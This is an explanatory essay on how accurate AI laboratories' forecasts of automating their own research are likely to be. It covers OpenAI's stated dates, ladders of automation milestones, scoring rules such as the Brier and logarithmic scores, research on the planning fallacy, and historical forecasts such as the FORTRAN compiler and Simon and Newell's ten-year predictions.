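# How reliable are AI laboratories' forecasts of automating their own work?

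## What is an insider forecast, and how can it be scored?

In October 2025 Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief executive and chief scientist of OpenAI, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that the company also aimed to have a full AI researcher, able to run projects on its own, by March 2028.

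An insider forecast is a dated prediction about a project by someone who works on it, leads it or profits from it. The project here is AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Insiders can see unreleased models and internal plans that outsiders can't. They also use their predictions to raise money and hire people.

These forecasts matter to regulators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the decisions that depend on the pace of automation: what companies must report, whether the law should require a minimum of human involvement, and where to set regulatory thresholds. A rule can take two years to write and bring into force. If the March 2028 forecast is right, work on such a rule should have started already, but if automation arrives in 2033, a rule drafted today may govern tools that nobody uses by then.

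A safety team inside a laboratory uses the forecast date of automation to decide what to build first. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two worries about automated AI research, that people will understand and control less of it and that they will have less time to react to its results. Monitoring tools therefore have to exist before AI systems take over the work. Outsiders also have little besides forecasts to plan with, since public evidence on automation inside the companies comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Better measurements would not fully replace forecast dates because, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out, the available metrics contain no clear threshold at which automation becomes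 too risky.

### Forecasts, targets, promises and remarks

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI stated a forecast or a goal. In the livestream's question session, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that both dates would hold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a post on X, he called the dates internal goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", a line quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A day after the livestream, The Information treated the goal as a forecast, writing of a "very specific prediction" about what OpenAI "expects".

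The difference matters because each kind of statement fits a different range of probabilities. The wordings below are invented, and the ranges are a rough guide to how they can fairly be read.

| Kind of statement | Example | Probability a listener could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 60% chance that we have it by March 2028" | The stated number; for a bare "we expect it", something above 50% |
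| Target | "Our goal is March 2028" | Anything from about 10% to 90% |
| Promise | "Customers will have it by March 2028" | 90% or more, if the speaker is sincere and would pay for failing |
| Remark | "We may be there by March 2028" | Anything above zero |

A target is a date an organisation aims for, which need not be the date it thinks most likely. A research director can set a target that the team has a one-in-four chance of meeting, because a tight deadline makes people drop side projects. This is sensible and honest, but a ministry would be mistaken to use that target in its plans as the median, the date that success is equally likely to come before or after.

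A forecast's wording can also soften while its date stays the same. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) were describing, in *Built for broad benefit*, an "internal belief" that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems working with staff. The Decoder interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The word "belief" suggests a forecast, but "may" and "significant fraction" make it so vague that an AI share of either 20% or 80% would arguably satisfy it.

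### A ladder of automation milestones

An automation milestone is a stated level at which AI does a defined share or kind of a laboratory's own work. Most published claims concern one of four levels, from the easiest to reach to the hardest:

1. AI writes a given share of the code.
2. AI completes whole tasks without help.
3. AI speeds up research as a whole by a given factor.
4. AI runs the research without people.

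The share of new code written by AI is the easiest measure to count. At Google it rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. But a high share doesn't show that the AI could have done the job alone, because a person may still have chosen every task, split it into pieces and thrown away the first few attempts.

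The usual measure for unaided tasks is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A four-hour horizon at 50% means that the AI succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. A claim has to include the success rate, since the same system has a shorter horizon at 80%, and it also has to include how much help the AI had. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own researchers, reports that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

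Long unaided tasks still need not make research much faster. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several stages. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If f = 0.8 and k = 10, four fifths of the work goes ten times faster and the whole goes about 3.6 times faster. However fast the AI is, the overall speedup cannot exceed 5. A commenter in the forum thread *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies the same reasoning to a case where 1% of the work gets little help, which caps the gain at a hundredfold. The commenter grants that an AI with superhuman judgement about which experiments to run could get around this cap, because needing fewer experiments would make up for running them slowly.

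Research activity can grow faster than research progress. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, and OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of research probably would not keep up with such counts. Claims about speed therefore need a number. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, a description that could fit a gain of 20% or a tripling.

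The last level is research without people. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, uses farming to explain how it differs from the others. Tractors multiply what a farmer can grow, but if every farmer vanished, the harvest would fall to zero. She distinguishes three points within this level. At "adequacy", AI left alone makes at least some progress. At "parity", losing the AI would slow research more than losing all the people. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the people. She writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Two insiders who name dates four years apart may therefore differ only in their definitions.

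Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about how fast a laboratory climbs from one level to the next. Some expected each bottleneck to be overcome as automation sped up the work on removing it. Others thought that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to specify and check, so fast progress on them only means reaching sooner the tasks where automation stalls. Some took a middle view, that research keeps producing new kinds of work that only people can do. The data needed to settle this will not be available soon. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for coming up with research ideas or setting research strategy, and they warn that evidence on such work may appear only shortly before full automation.

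Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed measure, a list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). The ratings are the staff's own judgement, but a list like this makes it harder to extrapolate from whatever is easiest to measure, which Epoch AI regards as the common weakness of existing forecasts.

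### How people arrive at a date, and what would settle it

An engineer who forecasts from the inside view starts with the project's details and plan. For example, the engineer might estimate four months to improve the agent's memory, note that the new data centre opens in spring, allow a quarter for testing, and calculate a completion date from these steps. A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores most of these details and looks at how similar projects, called the reference class, turned out. If eight of ten comparable projects took at least twice as long as planned, the forecaster would give the engineer's date a low probability, however sound each step looked.

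Both methods require judgment. The outside view depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and an automated researcher could reasonably be classed with software tools, with driverless cars or with nothing at all. The inside view is subject to a known bias called the planning fallacy, in which people tend to underestimate how long their own project will take even though they know that similar ones ran late. Psychologists have tested this in experiments on self-prediction.

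Whichever method produced its date, a forecast needs resolution criteria, a written test for deciding later whether it came true. OpenAI's March 2028 goal began without them. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that the aim was to have a true automated researcher "and define what that means". OpenAI defined the intern in the same September 2026 post in which it declared that goal met by its own measurements. It described a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, a number of tasks or an outside judge.

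A forecast's criterion must be practical to test as well as precise. Cotra has defined full automation as the point at which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. The threshold is exact, but no company will run that test. A usable criterion might be that the system completes half of a set of fifty month-long research tasks, chosen by outsiders, without human intervention by a fixed date.

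### Three scores

The simplest score is the slip ratio, the time a project took divided by the time forecast for it, which can be calculated from dates alone. A ratio of 1 means the project finished on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as forecast. In October 2025, the AI researcher was forecast for March 2028, 29 months later. If it arrives in August 2030, after 58 months, the slip ratio is 2. Both durations have to start from the same day, and counting from the start of a long project instead of from the announcement moves the ratio closer to 1.

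Forecasts stated as probabilities need different scoring methods. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that a laboratory will reach some milestone by the end of a year. A says 65%, B says 25%, and the laboratory does not reach it.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)².

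A gets 0.65² = 0.42 and B gets 0.25² = 0.06. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time.

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes its logarithm to base 2, which gives a result in bits. A had left 35% for failure and B 75%, so A scores log2(0.35) = −1.51 and B scores log2(0.75) = −0.42. Higher is better here. B's gain over A is

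log2(0.75/0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits.

A one-bit advantage means that a forecaster assigned twice as much probability to the actual outcome as a rival did. If the laboratory had reached the milestone, A would have gained log2(0.65/0.25), or about 1.4 bits.

Under both scores, forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes q but states p can expect a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, and the expected logarithmic penalty is also lowest there. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily. Someone who says 99% and turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a logarithmic penalty of 6.6 bits. The logarithmic penalty for a wrong forecast of 100% is infinite.

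One event is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Even if A's 65% was exactly right, the milestone would still fail 35% of the time, and B may have been lucky. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events a forecaster calls 70% likely should occur. A target stated without a probability cannot be checked this way until somebody assigns it one, and the result then depends on how they read the target. If OpenAI misses its March 2028 goal, reading the goal as an 80% chance of success gives a Brier score of 0.64, while reading it as a 30% chance gives 0.09.

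### Two traps in a track record

An unfinished project has no final slip ratio, only a minimum that grows every month. Imagine ten projects, each forecast to take two years. After four years, six have finished with an average ratio of 1.25, and the other four have ratios of at least 2. The average for all ten is therefore at least 1.55, so an analyst who counts only finished projects understates the slip. The median is safer in this case because the two middle ratios belong to finished projects and won't change.

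A forecasting record can also be distorted because it leaves out forecasts that have not yet come due. If a laboratory made one-year and three-year predictions in late 2025, only the one-year predictions can be scored in December 2026, and those were probably easier to get right.

Selective memory can also distort the score. People remember a famous failure for decades but rarely mention a project that finished on time. Suppose that 60 of 100 forecasts came true, and that people remember half of the misses but only a tenth of the hits. They will recall 20 misses and 6 hits, and conclude that insiders are right less than a quarter of the time. Company publicity creates the opposite bias, because press offices announce the goals their companies have met. Researchers can address both biases by fixing the list of forecasts before looking at outcomes. For instance, they could collect every dated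 prediction that a company's leaders published in a given year, and only then check what became of each.

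## Why do people underestimate how long their own projects take?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" for underestimating how long a project will take in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military's research agency that became a journal paper in 1979. They gave the examples of scientists and writers who had already missed many of their own schedules, and engineers who forecast repairs to power stations. People often made this mistake even when they were penalized for it.

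People may underestimate how long their projects will take because they rely on the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the project at hand rather than from how long similar projects took. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If twenty things each have an independent 5% chance of delaying it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, but a planner who considers them one at a time will find each unlikely. Safety margins are rarely large enough, because people start from their original estimate and don't move far from it.

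Kahneman later illustrated the problem with a team he had belonged to that was writing a school curriculum. All the members, including an expert on curricula, gave similarly short estimates of the time they still needed. Kahneman then asked the expert how long comparable teams had taken, and the expert recalled that they had needed several times as long as the estimates, if they finished at all. The team carried on, and the work took about as long as those teams' experience suggested.

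### Dates and confidence

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested the idea in five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. For the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average, the students' best estimate was that they would submit 33.9 days after the call. They predicted 27.4 days if everything went as well as it possibly could, and 48.6 days if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

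The students who finished took 55.5 days on average, a slip ratio of about 1.6. Only 30% met their best estimate, and slightly under half met even their worst-case date. Four more students had still not submitted when the researchers stopped checking two semesters later, so the average leaves out the slowest cases. Although most of the forecasts were too early, predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who named later dates generally did finish later.

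To test whether students believed their predictions or only hoped they would come true, the second study asked 104 students how sure they were. They chose tasks they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, they were 74% certain of finishing their academic tasks by the time they had predicted, but they finished only 37% of them by then. If every student had stated that average figure, the resulting Brier score would have been 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The gap of 37 percentage points is also large compared with ordinary overconfidence. In a literature review cited in OECD guidance for civil servants, events that people called 90% likely happened about 75% of the time.

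Outside deadlines influenced when the students finished more than their own forecasts did. Students with a deadline for their academic task predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0, shortly before the average deadline of 12.9 days. About 81% met the deadline, while only 39% finished by the time they had predicted.

Newer data from everyday life show similar delays. In *How do people plan digitally*, Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) followed 24,265 tasks that 957 new users entered into a planning app. Users marked 78% of the timed tasks complete later than they had intended, typically by about an hour, and abandoned 32% of all tasks. Some of the delay may be because people finish a task but tick it off later in the day. The researchers also suspect that users treat the time attached to a task more as an aspiration than a prediction, an ambiguity that also makes a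 company's target hard to score.

### Are other people more realistic?

Buehler and colleagues next compared people's forecasts with those of observers. They asked students to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, gave them one or two weeks to do it, and had the computer record when they finished. They then gave each of 123 observers, who were also students, information about one of the first group, including that student's predicted completion date. Some observers also saw the student's plans, some saw the student's account of when they had finished past assignments, and some saw both.

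The people doing the tutorial predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, an underestimate of 1.3 days. The observers predicted 8.5, an overestimate of 1.7 days. Ignoring direction, the observers' forecasts missed by 2.7 days on average and the doers' by 1.8, a difference too small to be statistically reliable in this sample. The forum essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken and believing the answer. These observers were not experienced, but their results are a reason to check how accurate an outsider's forecasts are before relying on them.

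The two groups did think differently. Almost half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2% of the people doing the task. Observers evidently don't need to know that record to be cautious about someone else's plan. Those who saw only the plans still predicted 8.0 days, and they were about six times as likely as the people doing the task to mention something that might go wrong.

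*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a much larger study from October 2026, found that observers were too optimistic. It examined 6,150 questions on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In each, a user had asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The final market prices implied that 49.4% of these outcomes would happen, and 45.0% did. Prices for outside events, such as elections, were nearly calibrated. When a personal outcome was still in doubt, with a final price between 20% and 80%, prices overstated its likelihood by 9.4 percentage points.

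The markets' users were optimistic themselves, not just copying the person concerned. Almost all markets opened at a default of 50%, and the bias appeared within a day of trading even if that person never placed a bet. Observers quickly pushed the price down towards the rate at which such events usually happen when the question was about outside events or misfortunes, such as falling ill, but hardly at all when it was about goals. Much of the correction came late and from the person, whose bets accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the right answer.

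The tutorial observers predicted when another student would do compulsory work, so they could safely assume that it would get done. The Manifold users were betting on personal goals and had to consider that the person might give up. Still, the Manifold result makes it hard to claim that being an outsider is enough to prevent optimism. Chen and colleagues found that users who had dealt with the person before were no better than strangers at picking the winning side, which suggests that knowing someone a little doesn't make up for not knowing how the work is going.

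An experienced outsider can also be optimistic about working time. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tests how well AI agents do financial work. A finance professional who helped design the test estimated that its tasks would take a human analyst 12.5 hours on average, but the analysts took more than 18. The estimate assumed an efficient worker using familiar methods, whereas the analysts had to follow unfamiliar marking schemes and prepare presentations.

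### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes of late projects, and more than one can operate at once. Each proposed cause implies a prediction that could help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is correct |
|---|---|
| People attend to the plan and neglect past cases | Forecasts get later when people have to connect past cases with the present one |
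| People remember past tasks as shorter than they were | Forecasts improve when people use written records instead of memory |
| People understate the time on purpose to win approval | Private forecasts are later than public ones |
| Clients and investors pick the most optimistic bid | Chosen bids are too low, while all bids taken together are not |

In another study, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for completing the work, only 3% were about possible obstacles, and 7% were about past experience, mostly earlier successes. The students were 84% sure of their dates, but 44% of them finished on time.

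The tutorial experiment tested this more directly. One group predicted as usual. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, which made little difference. A third group also worked out what date their usual habits implied and described how they might plausibly finish then. In that group the average bias almost vanished, and 60% finished by the date they had predicted, compared with 29% in the first group.

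People may need this extra prompting because they explain away their failures. Students blamed temporary circumstances more for their own missed target dates than for a friend's, so a broken computer last month seemed irrelevant to this month's essay. People may also see their own behaviour as less predictable than other people's, which would make the past seem a poor guide, though the evidence for this difference is mixed. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports that the difference replicated when one group judged themselves and another judged other people, but did not appear in new designs in which the same people judged both.

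In the tutorial study, the third group's forecasts were less biased but no more accurate, because some people were now too pessimistic by about as much as others were too optimistic. That group had also imagined a slower course of events, which alone might have made them cautious. In *Backward planning*, which reports four experiments, people who planned from the finish back to the present predicted longer completion times, with less bias. So changing how people plan can reduce the bias without using past cases.

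**Memory.** Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argue that people do use past tasks to make predictions, but remember those tasks as having taken less time than they did. A forecaster who reasons well from a false memory will therefore predict too early a date. This account has an advantage over the first because it can explain why experienced people keep making the same mistake.

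The tutorial data don't fit the memory account well. Students recalled usually finishing assignments about one day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial several days before it. If they had based their forecasts on those memories, they would have predicted finishing later than they did. This isn't a decisive test, because remembering how close to a deadline one finished is different from remembering how many hours one worked. The tutorial took about an hour, and the students mostly misjudged when they would start it. The memory account is more plausible for estimates of how long familiar work takes, such as debugging a program. Software teams often keep records of such tasks, so they could check engineers' memories against them.

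Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, attributes many bad forecasts to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits to get a project approved. Promoters have an incentive to do this, because if a government funds the tunnel that looks cheapest, an honest promoter may lose to a dishonest one. As a remedy, he proposes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that forecasts be based on the results of similar projects.

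Deception can't be the whole explanation, since students with no contract to win make the same error. In the study of weekly tasks, Buehler and colleagues told half the participants that the purpose was to check their accuracy, and those participants were just as optimistic as the rest. But in an experiment by Stephanie Pezzo, Mark Pezzo and Eric Stone, people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias. This suggests a wish to make a good impression, which could influence people who don't intend to deceive.

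Overrun figures alone don't show whether the promoters of large projects meant to mislead. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that planners had been too optimistic about both difficulties and benefits in 78% of the projects they studied, according to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*. Dishonest promoters and sincere enthusiasts would both produce this pattern. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, have also objected that a project's scope often changes between the first budget and the final bill, so part of an overrun is the cost of building something different. Comparing what promoters told the public with what they wrote in confidential plans at the time would provide better evidence of their motives, and the same comparison would be informative for AI companies.

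**Selection.** Projects can run late even if forecasters are honest and unbiased as a group. Suppose ten painters estimate a job that would take any of them 100 hours, and their errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 hours. The lowest estimate will average about 69 hours, so a client who always hires the lowest bidder will typically see a slip ratio of about 1.4. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders and with greater uncertainty about the job.

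People underestimate even more when they know less about the work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which 35 software companies bid for the same project. The 17 that had taken part in a preliminary phase, and so knew more about the work, bid as much as 70% higher on average than the others. Companies with experience of similar projects bid about 60% higher than those without it. A client choosing on price would therefore tend to hire a company that understood the job less well.

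Similar selection happens inside organisations, because managers are more likely to start projects that look quick. It can also affect AI forecasts if investors prefer companies that predict early dates, or if journalists mostly quote the boldest forecasts. Selection doesn't explain the thesis results, however, because nobody chose those students for their optimism and they all had to write a thesis. To measure how much selection contributes elsewhere, researchers would need the rejected forecasts as well as the selected ones.

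### Where the bias is missing

Underestimation is less universal than the thesis study might suggest. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, reviewed research on predictions of working time. Underestimates were more common than overestimates in engineering and management studies, but not in psychology studies. In their later book, they put the average error at 20% to 30% and found no general tendency to underestimate or overestimate across all tasks. However, software projects of at least 100 working hours overran their estimates by a median of about 20%.

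They suggest that short laboratory tasks, such as folding paper, leave little room for surprises. Larger projects have more steps that a planner can forget and more that can go badly wrong, such as a supplier going bankrupt. AI R&D projects are clearly among the larger ones.

Many studies report that people overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones, but the 2012 review warns that this may partly be a statistical artefact. If an estimator says "10 hours" for every task, and half take 5 hours and half take 15, the estimates are right on average. But when the tasks are sorted by how long they actually took, the short ones appear overestimated and the long ones underestimated. If instead every task takes 10 hours and the estimates vary between 5 and 15, sorting by estimate produces the opposite pattern, with the short estimates too low and the long ones too high. Shape of Code's *What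 is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports this second pattern in companies' records of small internal tasks, where staff tend to underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. Readers need to know how the researchers sorted the tasks before they can draw conclusions from either pattern.

Estimating working hours is also different from estimating a delivery date, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen complain that many studies confuse the two. An engineer may correctly estimate that a job needs 100 hours and still deliver it three months late because other work intervened. The 20% overrun for software projects is in hours of work, while the thesis students' 64% is in calendar days. AI companies forecast automation by calendar date, so the thesis figure is the closer comparison in that respect.

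### From a student's thesis to an invention

A company with investors faces some pressures that a student doesn't. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people who could earn money for being among the fastest at folding origami predicted shorter times than an unpaid group, but took about as long. In another, participants who wrote about having power over someone else then gave more optimistic estimates for a formatting task than those who wrote about lacking power. Neither experiment involved executives, but together they suggest that ambition and authority, which laboratory leaders have plenty of, would make forecasts more optimistic without making the work correspondingly faster.

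Companies can also meet a date in ways most students can't, by hiring people, buying computers or moving staff from other projects. Or they can deliver less. Software developers' estimates became more accurate when their employers included accuracy in performance reviews, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen caution that developers may do this by cutting features or quality to fit the estimate. Delivering less is easiest when nobody has set the criteria in advance. OpenAI defined its research intern only afterwards, so an outsider can't tell whether the company met its original aim or a reduced one.

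It is harder to generalise from known tasks to inventions. Every thesis student could see what a finished thesis looked like and knew that thousands of people had written one. A laboratory that forecasts a fully automated researcher doesn't know all the steps, or whether its present methods can get there. Kahneman and Tversky regarded some forecasts of this kind as essentially unique, and gave as an example the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. An expert making such a forecast has almost no past results to consult, so neglect of past results, which best explains the students' errors, is a much weaker explanation here.

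Even the direction of the error is less certain for inventions. The building in the earlier example needed everything to go right, but an invention may need only one of several approaches to work. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of succeeding by some date, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Someone who considers only the favourite approach would estimate 20%, which is too pessimistic. In practice, there are usually several possible routes to a result, each with a long list of requirements.

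Kahneman and Tversky offered a partial solution to the lack of comparable cases. A forecaster can compare the percentages by which two new technologies exceeded their plans, even if their costs and schedules have nothing in common, because these percentages depend on how realistically people plan. Slip ratios apply the same method to time, so we can use them to compare today's AI forecasts with those of people who automated other skilled work, including the programmers who set out in the 1950s to make a computer write its own code.

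## What did the builders of the first compilers predict?

In late 1953 John Backus, a programmer at IBM, proposed a program that would write other programs, which programmers now call a compiler. Users of the company's next scientific computer, the 704, would type in formulas, and the compiler would translate them into instructions for the machine. Backus's team named it FORTRAN, for "formula translating", and IBM sent it to customers in April 1957.

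A computer carries out only simple instructions, such as fetching a number from a memory cell or adding two numbers. Backus (1981) recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that before 1954 programmers wrote almost all of these themselves. With a compiler, they could write X = A*B + C and get the instructions to fetch A, multiply it by B, add C and store the result. The compiler translates the formula once, before the program runs, and doesn't check whether it is the right formula.

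The phrase "automatic programming" meant many things in the early 1950s. To some people it meant only using names instead of numbers for instructions and memory cells. *FORTRAN I* quotes a 1957 paper in which the FORTRAN team said it wanted the IBM 704 to "code problems for itself" as well as people did, but without their errors. Enthusiasts had already promoted other systems as having almost human powers of understanding. Those systems were clumsy and slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, so most programmers concluded that a machine could not write efficient code.

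### The promises of 1954

In November 1954, before the team had begun to write the FORTRAN compiler, IBM (1954) issued a preliminary report on it. The report said that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". It also predicted that compiled programs would run about as fast as handwritten ones and that a much wider range of people would be able to use the 704.

The report also promised to solve problems for less than half the usual cost, based on a breakdown of typical spending. Of each dollar spent on a typical problem, less than 25 cents went to analysis and "programming" (working out a method), more than 25 cents to people coding and debugging, about 25 cents to machine time for debugging, and about 25 cents to running the finished program. If coding and debugging disappeared, less than 50 cents would remain.

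This forecast covered one stage of the work. The passages on costs and benefits don't predict how many programmers would be needed, although a reader who learned that most of a programmer's daily work would soon disappear could easily have concluded that the number would fall.

### Six months, for two years

In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704. They said the compiler would be ready in about six months, and they kept giving that estimate until it was finished. Counting from December 1954, the compiler took 28 months, a slip ratio of 28/6, or about 4.7.

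The ratio of actual to predicted time depends heavily on which of the team's repeated six-month estimates we score. The estimate was too short by a factor of three in October 1955 and by a factor of two in April 1956, but it was correct in October 1956. Measuring from the project's approval, around January 1954, also makes the team's forecast look better, because the plan then becomes 17 months and the outcome 39, a ratio of 2.3. The finish date is debatable too, because one customer, United Aircraft, was doing useful work with part of the system from the summer of 1956.

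The delivery date is well documented, but the six-month estimate rests on Backus's memory. In *Transcript of Presentation*, the record of a 1978 talk, Backus tells the same story and admits to a poor memory. For years he had told people that his team took the idea of algebraic notation from a system at MIT, until one of his letters from 1954 showed that they had been considering it before they heard of that system. His account of the estimate may also be neater than what happened, though it hardly flatters him.

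In Backus's account of the delay, the team had three efforts under way in February 1955 and believed these would produce most of the compiler. But the 704 had only three index registers, the counters a program uses to step through lists of numbers, and sharing them out efficiently proved very hard. Backus suggested that the first parts of the compiler should treat the machine as having unlimited registers, and that later parts should fit the result into three. This required three new sections, so the plan had left out half of the finished compiler's six sections. Debugging then took from the spring of 1956 until early 1957. The team rented hotel rooms to sleep in by day so that they could use the computer all night.

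Forgetting steps is consistent with the planning fallacy. It seems less likely that the team deliberately gave low estimates, at least to its own managers, who paid for the project for years without asking for a formal budget. The team had a reason to impress customers, but those customers had already ordered their machines.

The FORTRAN team spent much of its time making the compiled programs fast. Alan Perlis and his colleagues began a less ambitious compiler, called IT, in the autumn of 1955 and had it running about a year later. Perlis used to annoy Backus by asking why FORTRAN had taken 25 person-years when one of his own graduate students had written IT in a summer. The FORTRAN team was quicker with an improved version, FORTRAN II, which it started planning in September 1957 and released the following spring. Grace Mitchell wrote most of the new code and delivered it ahead of schedule.

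### Faster programs and more programmers

The customers at those early talks were sceptical above all about efficiency, and they were wrong about it. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that compiled programs ran at about the same speed as handwritten ones. He later conceded that the team had promised this speed more from faith than from knowledge, so the customers' doubts were reasonable. It would still have been a bad mistake to conclude from the missed dates that the method would never work.

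One FORTRAN statement produced seven machine instructions on average. A contract programming company that kept careful records found that each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much as before, and programming a job often took a tenth as long. These figures come from Backus, whose employer made FORTRAN, but customers were evidently convinced. Within about 18 months of its release, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 machines equipped to use it.

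We can use these figures to check the promise about cost. In 1958 Backus put programming and debugging at between half and three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem by the older methods. If FORTRAN made that share four times cheaper and left the rest alone, Amdahl's law gives an overall gain of between

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 and 1 / (0.25 + 0.75/4) ≈ 2.3.

The total therefore fell by more than half only where programming and debugging had made up more than two thirds of it. This was a fairly good forecast for a sales document.

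The promise about debugging was much less accurate, and Backus himself called it "hopelessly optimistic". The team had expected so few errors that the first version was weak at detecting them. The operator's manual contained 32 pages of error stops, and customers kept sending telegrams about bugs until late summer 1957. A compiler could prevent slips in machine instructions, but people still made mistakes in their formulas.

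Demand for programmers grew. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, a history of the profession, notes that there were no programmers in 1945. By 1967 the United States had at least 100,000. Salaries were rising fast, and industry observers thought the country needed 50,000 more programmers immediately.

Faster programming can increase the total amount of programming work. Suppose a company writes 100 programs a year and each takes 40 days, which makes 4,000 days of work. A compiler cuts this to 10 days per program. If the company still wants 100 programs, it needs only 1,000 days. But if the time saved makes 600 programs worth writing, it needs 6,000. Total work grows whenever the number of programs rises by a larger factor than the time per program falls.

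Across the industry, demand for programs clearly rose enough for the occupation to keep growing after automatic programming arrived. Compilers can't explain all of the increase, because computers were also becoming cheaper and more common, and every new machine needed programs. We don't know how large the occupation would have become without compilers. The employment figures also show that the share of code written by machines reveals little about jobs. A machine was writing most of the 704's instructions by 1958, much as AI now writes most of Google's new code, and employers were still short of programmers nine years later.

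### Simon and Newell's ten years

While IBM's customers were getting used to FORTRAN, the artificial intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made bolder forecasts. Their *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) was an address that Simon had given in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four predictions.

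The last two are almost impossible to score. Simon said in the same speech that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting, so whether the music forecast came true depends on which critics we ask. The chess forecast is the clearest case. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, although it didn't take his title.

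When the theorem forecast came true depends on how one defines "discover" and "important". In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but a person had posed the problem and few people outside the field had heard of it. By 2026 AI had settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which should satisfy stricter definitions.

Simon went further in 1965, when he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

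| Forecast | Due | Came true | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN compiler ready (from December 1954) | Mid-1955 | April 1957 | 4.7 |
| Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997, if beating the champion counts | 4.0 |
| Computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Between 1996 and 2026 | 3.9 to 6.9 |
| Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Not by December 2026 | At least 3 |

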